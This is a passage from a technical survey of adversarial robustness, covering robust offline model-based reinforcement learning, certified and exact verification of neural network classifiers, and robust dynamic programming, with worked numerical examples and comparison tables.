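Q − γ(ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − γ) ≤ Q̂ ≤ Q + γε₁/(1 − γ)

Here ε₁ is the model's largest error in matching the target during rollouts, and ε₂ is the largest gap between the target and the value of the real next state. With γ = 0.99, the estimate can exceed the true value by up to 99ε₁, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

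### The Stackelberg method

In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that RAMBO's alternating updates hold either the policy or the world model fixed while changing the other, even though the worst model depends on the policy. Their method, ROMBRL, treats planning as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy is the leader and moves first, taking into account the best response of the follower, the world model.

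In the simpler version, the policy's weights θ change in the direction

∇_θ V − (∇²_φθ L)ᵀ (∇²_φ L)⁻¹ ∇_φ V

where L is the model's penalized loss. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second corrects for how the model's best response will shift when the policy changes.

The full method also restores the constraint that RAMBO dropped. It measures the model's average distance D from the fitted model, using KL divergence, and updates the multiplier after each step:

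μ ← max( 0, μ + η(D − ε) )

The penalty grows while the model is outside the allowed radius ε and shrinks while it is inside. This lets the designer control the size of the set, although the model can still be outside it at any given moment.

The correction to the policy gradient may matter less than the restored constraint. If the inner search has found the unique worst model in a fixed set, Danskin's theorem lets us compute the policy gradient with that model held fixed. The correction in the constrained version of the formula is then zero, so it can help only when the inner search is inexact.

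Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on one Walker2d dataset. Stackelberg updates with a fixed penalty did only marginally better than alternating updates, while the full method did much better. But the full method adds both a learned multiplier and a new correction. Testing alternating updates with a learned multiplier would show how much of the gain comes from enforcing the constraint.

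They also prove their own performance guarantee and report errors in two lemmas that Uehara and Sun used for a related algorithm. The reported errors concern a variant with a likelihood-based set, not the total variation version that RAMBO cites. For Gaussian models, Chen and colleagues calculate how large the set must be to contain the real environment with high probability. Their result assumes many samples of every recorded state-action pair, but in a continuous problem the same pair rarely occurs twice.

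To test robustness, they ran the finished policies in environments with altered dynamics, adding random noise to the change in the state at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of that change. The table shows average scores on nine D4RL datasets and includes MOBILE, a planner that penalizes uncertain predictions.

| Method | Standard dynamics | Noisy dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
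| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

Noise may not explain all of RAMBO's drop of nearly 17 points. Its standard score comes from a public code repository, while the noisy score apparently comes from new training runs. Two of the averages from those runs, both on Walker2d, were below 20, which could mean that training failed. ROMBRL also had the lowest average error on three simulated fusion-reactor control tasks with noise, at 47.1 compared with 167.6 for RAMBO.

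Chen and colleagues describe these environments as adversarial, but the noise was random rather than chosen to hurt a particular policy. The tests therefore measure average performance under slightly different dynamics. A policy could pass them and still have a much lower value under the worst model in its uncertainty set.

### Testing with a fresh world model

A direct test would freeze the policy and train new world models against it, using new random seeds and new critics. Only models inside the uncertainty set would count. If a new model gave the policy a value of 2 and the original gave 7, the original search missed a worse model. The evaluator would probably need to try many settings, since Andam and colleagues found that the best settings for an observation adversary differ from agent to agent.

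Researchers have run similar tests with other adversaries. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) evaluates each frozen agent against a newly trained adversary on four control tasks, but these agents didn't learn from a RAMBO-type world model. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) attacks policies after offline training by altering their actions. Average reward on the Ant robot fell below zero, and the offline policies were more vulnerable than those trained online. These results show that offline training can leave serious weaknesses, but altering actions doesn't test a policy against a different world model that fits the data.

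No published study appears to have trained a new model adversary against a frozen policy from RAMBO, ROMI or ROMBRL, so the claim that these planners mask their worst cases is an inference from how they train. Training raises the worst-case value that the search finds, and some of that gain can come from the search becoming less accurate, as it can with adversarially trained classifiers.

The results with small penalty weights suggest that the search is weak, but they don't show that training made it weaker. Researchers could test this by running the same search on a policy from RAMBO and on one trained without an adversary, then comparing each result with the lowest value a much stronger search finds for the same policy. If the ordinary search fell equally short on both policies, it would be weak, but there would be no sign of masking.

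## Exact and certified worst cases

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A certificate gives an upper bound on the damage that any allowed change could do. If computed correctly, this bound is at least as large as the true worst-case damage, though it may be much larger.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, a range that each neuron's value cannot leave. Take the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.5) again, with a budget of 0.1, but replace the linear classifier with a network that has two ReLU neurons:

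h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network answers "yes", the correct label, when s is positive. At the original image, s is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its center μ and radius r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU only needs to act on the two ends of the range.

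| Quantity | Center | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Input to h₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Input to h₂ | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| s | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The range for s includes negative values, so IBP cannot certify this image. FGSM darkens the second pixel to 0.4, which lowers the score to 0.3. The true minimum therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.3.

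IBP is loose here because it ignores how the two neurons depend on each other. It combines the lowest h₁, which needs a first pixel of 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs a first pixel of 0.7. A tighter method, called a linear relaxation, keeps track of the pixels by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Over the range from −0.1 to 0.5, the second neuron never rises above this line:

h₂ ≤ (5/6)(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4)

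Subtracting the line from h₁ gives s ≥ x₁/3 + 11x₂/6 − 2/3, which is at least 0.23 for every allowed image. This certifies that the answer stays "yes".

### Exact verification by constraint solving

Finding the exact minimum requires checking two cases, because the second neuron can be on or off. The first is always on, since its input never drops below 0.4. If the second neuron is on, s = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If it is off, s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.5 as long as the neuron stays off. The true minimum is therefore 0.3, which FGSM had already found.

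Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give this kind of case analysis to a constraint solver. For a neuron with output h and an input a between l and u, they add a switch t that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u·t,  h ≤ a − l(1 − t)

When t = 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and when t = 1, they force h to equal a. The solver then either finds an allowed input that the network misclassifies or proves that none exists.

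Each neuron that could switch on or off may double the number of cases to check. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*), so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. But bounds that are quick to compute can show in advance that most neurons won't switch. In one digit classifier trained for verification, only about 121 of 4,804 neurons could switch within a perturbation budget of 0.1, and checking an image took 3.5 seconds on average. A PGD-trained network of the same design had about 546 such neurons and took 136 seconds per image.

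Tjeng and colleagues completed the calculation for every MNIST test image on several networks. The table compares the exact share of images that are vulnerable or already misclassified with the share that PGD found. The convolutional networks were trained by minimizing a certified bound, and each row is a separate network trained for its own budget.

| Network | Budget | Error under PGD | Exact error |
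|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional, trained on a certified bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Convolutional, trained on a certified bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Convolutional, trained on a certified bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Convolutional, trained on a certified bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

The difference between the last two columns is each network's obscurity to PGD, which evaluators can normally only bound from below. It was 0.7 points on the PGD-trained network, so nearly all of that network's measured robustness was real. At the largest budget, it was almost 10 points on a network that had never been trained against PGD and whose training did not reward making PGD fail. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was close to the edge of the budget.

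More restarts don't always close such a gap. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts. An exhaustive search found an image within the same budget of 0.1 that the network misclassified as a 2.

### Did adversarial training weaken the attack?

Exact verification can also show whether training made a network robust or only made adversarial examples harder to find. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared an ordinary digit classifier with a PGD-trained one of the same design, each with only 72 hidden neurons. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the network predict that class.

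They then used Reluplex, an exact verifier, to check whether a smaller change would work. They lowered the distance if it would and raised it if not, continuing this binary search until they knew the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

The verifier finished for both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the smallest change that fooled the network averaged 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the PGD-trained one, so adversarial training made the network about four times harder to fool on average, whatever the attack. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, a smaller change was enough to fool the PGD-trained network than the ordinary one.

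The attack's shortfall was about the same on both networks, 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the adversarially trained one. If adversarial training had mainly hidden adversarial examples, the attack should have fallen further short on the adversarially trained network. This is good evidence against masking in that network, but the network is very small, and the attack wasn't the PGD attack used in training.

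The attack sometimes did much worse than average, missing changes 30% or 40% smaller than the ones it found. Random starting steps hardly helped in those cases, but after a small step toward the verified answer, gradient descent went straight to it. The gradients were therefore usable, but the attack had followed them to a local minimum.

### The bracket on CIFAR-10

For any one network, a certificate and an attack together give a bracket:

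certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The table shows both ends for three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. RobustBench, the public ranking, places Bartoldson and colleagues' network first for accuracy under attack. SortNet is a design that limits how fast the network's outputs can change. Its figures come from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), which set a record for certified accuracy by adding synthetic training images.

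| Network | Unmodified images | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | None listed | 73.71% |
| SortNet | 54.75% | 41.78% | At most 54.75% |
| Five-layer network trained for verification | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |

The highest true robust accuracy among SortNet and the networks in the ranking is between about 42% and 74%. The uncertainty about a single network can be much larger or smaller. The five-layer network's true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points, while the top network's could in principle be anywhere below 73.71%. Exact verification is impractical for such a large network, and bounds that take little compute are usually very loose on a network that wasn't trained for them.

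New attacks can still lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. MeanSparse modifies the top network by adding a step that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used BPDA to get around the added step lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

PGD came close to the exact figures on small PGD-trained networks, so the top network's true robust accuracy seems unlikely to be near zero. But the largest of those exact comparisons covered handwritten digits, and together they provide little evidence on whether PGD's estimate is off by a few percentage points on a network thousands of times larger.

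### Training for a certificate

A designer can train a network on its certified bound directly. IBP training takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each wrong class, then computes the cross-entropy loss on this artificial set of scores. The result is an upper bound U on the worst-case loss L:

U(θ) = L(θ) + slack(θ)

The slack between the certified bound and the true worst-case loss L is never negative. Certified training can make progress only by lowering L or tightening the bound, and a tighter bound makes the network easier to verify. Adversarial training can lower its loss without lowering L, by making worst-case inputs harder for the attack to find.

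Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt to the bound in this way. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 31.6% of test images for a network trained on its bounds, while a slow solver certified 32.0%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%. For networks that weren't trained for the verifier, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certificate that was quick to compute covered less than half of the true safe distance.

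IBP also takes little computation. On a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 8.5 for seven-step PGD training. They had to start training with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it slowly, because the initial ranges are otherwise too wide to learn from.

The drawback is lower accuracy, because keeping every range narrow restricts what the network can compute. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the IBP network misclassified 84% of unmodified images, compared with 49% for ordinary training. The IBP network was certifiably robust on 6% of images.

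Linear relaxations give tighter bounds than IBP and so leave less slack for the network to remove. Training on them has nonetheless consistently given worse results than IBP, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds that make the loss harder to minimize.

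A common linear relaxation can make the bound change discontinuously with the weights. For a ReLU with input a and output h, it uses the lower bound h ≥ a if the input's range extends further above zero than below, and h ≥ 0 otherwise. Suppose a small weight update shifts the range from (−0.50, 0.51) to (−0.51, 0.50). At an input of −0.5, the lower bound on h jumps from −0.5 to 0. The gradient does not account for this jump, so a step that should lower the loss may raise it. By contrast, the ends of IBP's ranges move continuously with the weights. A bound that is better for checking a finished network can therefore be worse for training.

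Current methods for ReLU networks mix the IBP loss with an adversarial one. Melis and colleagues combine IBP with a term that trains the network's predictions on PGD inputs to match those of an adversarially trained network on the unmodified images. The combined loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case. The guarantee comes from a separate verifier that checks the finished network, so training only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

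At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still gives the lead to Lipschitz-bounded networks such as SortNet. Their layers guarantee that no class score changes by more than K times the largest pixel change. A change of ε can lower the correct score by at most Kε and raise another by at most Kε, so the prediction holds as long as

ε < (highest score − second-highest score) / 2K

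With K = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the certificate covers every change below 0.05, or about 12.7/255. Computing it takes only one evaluation of the network. In an ordinary network, K is usually too large for the certificate to be useful, so the designer has to control K in every layer and train for large gaps.

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any design. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correct class would get at least 90% of the votes, no change with an ℓ₂ length below about 0.32 can alter the majority. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly, is only about 1.5/255 per value, which helps explain why smoothing gives weak certificates for the ℓ∞ budgets discussed here. Each prediction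 also requires running the network many times, and because the vote share is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Robust dynamic programming

Planners can also compute exact worst cases if the uncertainty set has the right structure. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui studied sets that factor by state and action. In such a set, every state-action pair has its own list of possible next-state distributions, and the adversary's choice at one pair doesn't restrict its choice at any other. The worst-case value of the best policy then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

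V(s) = max over a of min over p ∈ U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

The search over whole world models splits into a separate minimum for each pair. Whatever the starting values, each application of the right-hand side multiplies their distance from the solution by at most γ.

Suppose an operator can run a machine at full or reduced speed, and the machine earns nothing once it has broken down. At full speed it earns 2 per day, and the estimated chance of a breakdown is 10%, but the data are consistent with anything up to 20%. At reduced speed it earns 1.5 per day, with an estimated chance of 5% and a maximum of 10%. Let γ be 0.9.

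A broken machine is worth 0 and a working one is worth more, so the worst distribution is always the one with the highest chance of a breakdown. The inner minimum requires no search, and the equation for a working machine becomes

V = max( 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V,  1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V )

Starting from V = 0, the first five rounds give V = 2, 3.44, 4.48, 5.22 and 5.76, and full speed ahead is the better choice in each. From the sixth round on, reduced speed is better, and V converges to 7.89.

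| Speed | Value with estimated risk | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10.53 | 7.14 |
| Reduced | 10.34 | 7.89 |

A planner that treated the estimates as exact would choose full speed. The robust planner chooses reduced speed, and its average return is at least 7.89 if the real breakdown rates lie within the stated limits.

### Sets that do not factor

In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that even evaluating a fixed policy in the worst case is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. When the adversary's choices at different states depend on each other, the planner can no longer solve for each state separately. They also showed that dynamic programming still works if the adversary's choices are linked only among the actions available in the same state, although the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

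RAMBO's uncertainty set limits the model's average squared error over the dataset, so it doesn't factor into a separate set for each state-action pair. A larger error at one pair reduces the error allowed at the others. Suppose the data contain two pairs equally often, and the average squared total variation distance may be at most 0.01. The model can be off by 0.1 at both pairs, or by 0.141 at one and 0 at the other, but not by 0.141 at both.

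A planner could replace this set with the smallest factored set that contains it, which allows an error of 0.141 at each pair separately. This still gives a valid lower bound, but a more pessimistic one. Suppose a plan earns 10 only if it succeeds at both pairs, and the fitted model gives each step a 90% chance of success. The table shows the undiscounted expected reward.

| Models considered | Lowest expected reward |
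|---|---|
| Fitted model only | 8.1 |
| Average error limited, as in RAMBO's set | 6.4 |
| Smallest factored set containing it | 5.8 |

Factoring loses information in the same way as IBP, which lets each neuron take its own worst value even when no single input produces all of them. The loss of information grows quickly with the number of pairs. With 100 equally common pairs, the same allowance permits a complete error at any one of them, so the smallest factored set must permit complete errors at all of them at once. The worst-case reward in the example then falls to 0.

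The planner could instead limit the error to 0.1 at every pair. This smaller factored set lies inside the original one and gives less pessimistic values, but it may exclude the real environment if the fitted model's errors are concentrated in a few places. Separate limits based on how often each pair occurs in the data would be better justified. But the robots in RAMBO's benchmark have continuous states, so the same pair hardly ever recurs, and exact dynamic programming would need a table with infinitely many entries.

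### Bounds on a policy's outputs

The methods that bound a classifier's scores can also bound the actions of an agent whose observations an attacker may change. They give a lower and an upper limit on each action for all observations within the attacker's budget. If every action in that range is acceptable, the agent is safe from observation attacks within that budget at that step.

Bounding the effect of an attack on each step isn't enough over many steps. Suppose a robot is walking 0.8 meters from a cliff, and the bounds show that a false observation can shift each step sideways by at most 0.1 meters. After nine steps the robot could be over the edge, even though no single shift is large enough to push it off from its normal path. The bounds computed along that path also don't cover the unfamiliar positions that the attack leads it into. Andam and colleagues classify both SA-Reg and Radial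 as methods that ignore such long-term effects.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, combine action bounds with dynamic programming in their method, WocaR-RL. If A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker can induce in state s′, the worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ ∈ A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

The observation budget resets at every step, so this adversary can choose independently in each state, and the equation gives the exact worst case. Convex bounds produce a set that contains A(s′) and possibly other actions. Solving the equation with this set instead of A(s′) gives a certified lower bound on the worst-case value.

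WocaR-RL as implemented loses the guarantee. It trains a network to approximate Q from sampled transitions, and for continuous actions it searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps. Errors in the network or the search can make the estimate too high. Liang and colleagues found that the search converged well, so the network is probably the larger concern. WocaR-RL had poor worst-case returns against the attackers of Andam and colleagues, which shows that valid bounds on single actions can give little protection once a method adds learned estimates to them.

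Advis, by Andam and colleagues, doesn't need the extra network. It uses the bounds to construct a pessimistic policy, in which good actions get their lowest possible probability and bad ones their highest. It then estimates that policy's return by reweighting recorded episodes. But it classifies actions as good or bad by their estimated values in normal operation, and an attack can change those values, so the estimate isn't a lower bound over all attackers either. Randomized smoothing can provide guarantees for trained policies, but Liang and colleagues describe that work as mostly theoretical.

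### When reality lies outside the limits

A certificate applies only to changes within the budget, so an image certified at 8/255 may still be misclassified at 9/255 or after a slight rotation. Exact verifiers can handle some other kinds of change, such as certain blurs, but Tjeng and colleagues note that nobody has a satisfactory definition of all the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person.

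Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a truck for a car can be certified to repeat the mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking predictions against the test labels, which aren't available for images in use.

A planner's worst-case value is a reliable lower bound only if the uncertainty set contains the real environment. If the machine's actual chance of a breakdown at reduced speed is 15%, its value is 6.38, below the worst case of 7.89 from the exact calculation. Solving the robust Bellman equation more accurately wouldn't reveal that the 10% limit is too low, because the limit is an input to the equation. The operator could discover this only by recording more breakdowns.
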